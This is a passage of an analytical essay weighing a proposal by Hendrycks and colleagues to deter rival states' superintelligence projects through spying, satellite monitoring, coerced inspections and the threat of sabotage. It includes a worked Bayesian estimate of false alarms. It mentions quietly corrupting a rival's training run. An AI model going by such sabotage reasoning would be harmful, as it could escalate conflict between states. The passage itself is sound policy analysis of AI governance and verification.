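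One can object that states cannot observe a rival's progress nearly well enough. The illustrative estimate for unreleased models spans six months and has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. Researchers can develop new methods on a handful of chips, and a data centre gives off the same heat whatever it trains. Intelligence would also go out of date faster if AI systems began doing AI research by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest might compress ten years of progress into one. A spy's report that was two months old would then miss as much progress as ordinarily takes twenty months.

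Hendrycks and colleagues consider spying easy, because at most companies a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would let a foreign agency read what the engineers tell each other. That may be true today, but they also want governments to help laboratories protect their models from terrorists and rogue states, and much of that protection would also keep out a rival power's spies. Beijing's limits on researchers' travel have already closed off part of another source of information.

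A better reply is that deterrence doesn't require a precise estimate of the lag. A state needs to know only whether its rival has begun one very large project, and a very large data centre is hard to hide from satellites. This argument is persuasive as long as building superintelligence requires such a site. It becomes less persuasive as methods improve and developers learn to spread training over many places. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that development may one day need less centralisation and fewer chips.

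They would therefore add inspections, which states could demand by threatening sabotage. To keep a laboratory's secrets from human inspectors, an AI system might examine its code on site and report only whether the laboratory had kept to the agreed limits. They admit that this is speculative. Bollfrass's finding that inspections improve nuclear estimates supports the general idea, but countries accepted those inspections under agreements, not under threat of attack. A government that expects sabotage may suspect that the inspectors are choosing targets.

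It is also possible that uncertainty deters by itself, since a state that cannot be sure of hiding may decide not to try. But the same uncertainty makes its rival more likely to attack something harmless. Suppose that there is a 2 per cent chance in a given year that a suspicious project is a real bid for superintelligence. Analysts raise the alarm over 80 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of harmless projects. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

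0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14 per cent,

so about six alarms in seven would be false. If inspections reduced false alarms from 10 per cent of harmless projects to 1 per cent, the figure would rise to 62 per cent. At 14 per cent few governments would bomb a data centre, but one that feared losing everything might quietly corrupt a training run, and the victim would have to guess whether the attack was a warning or the start of a war.
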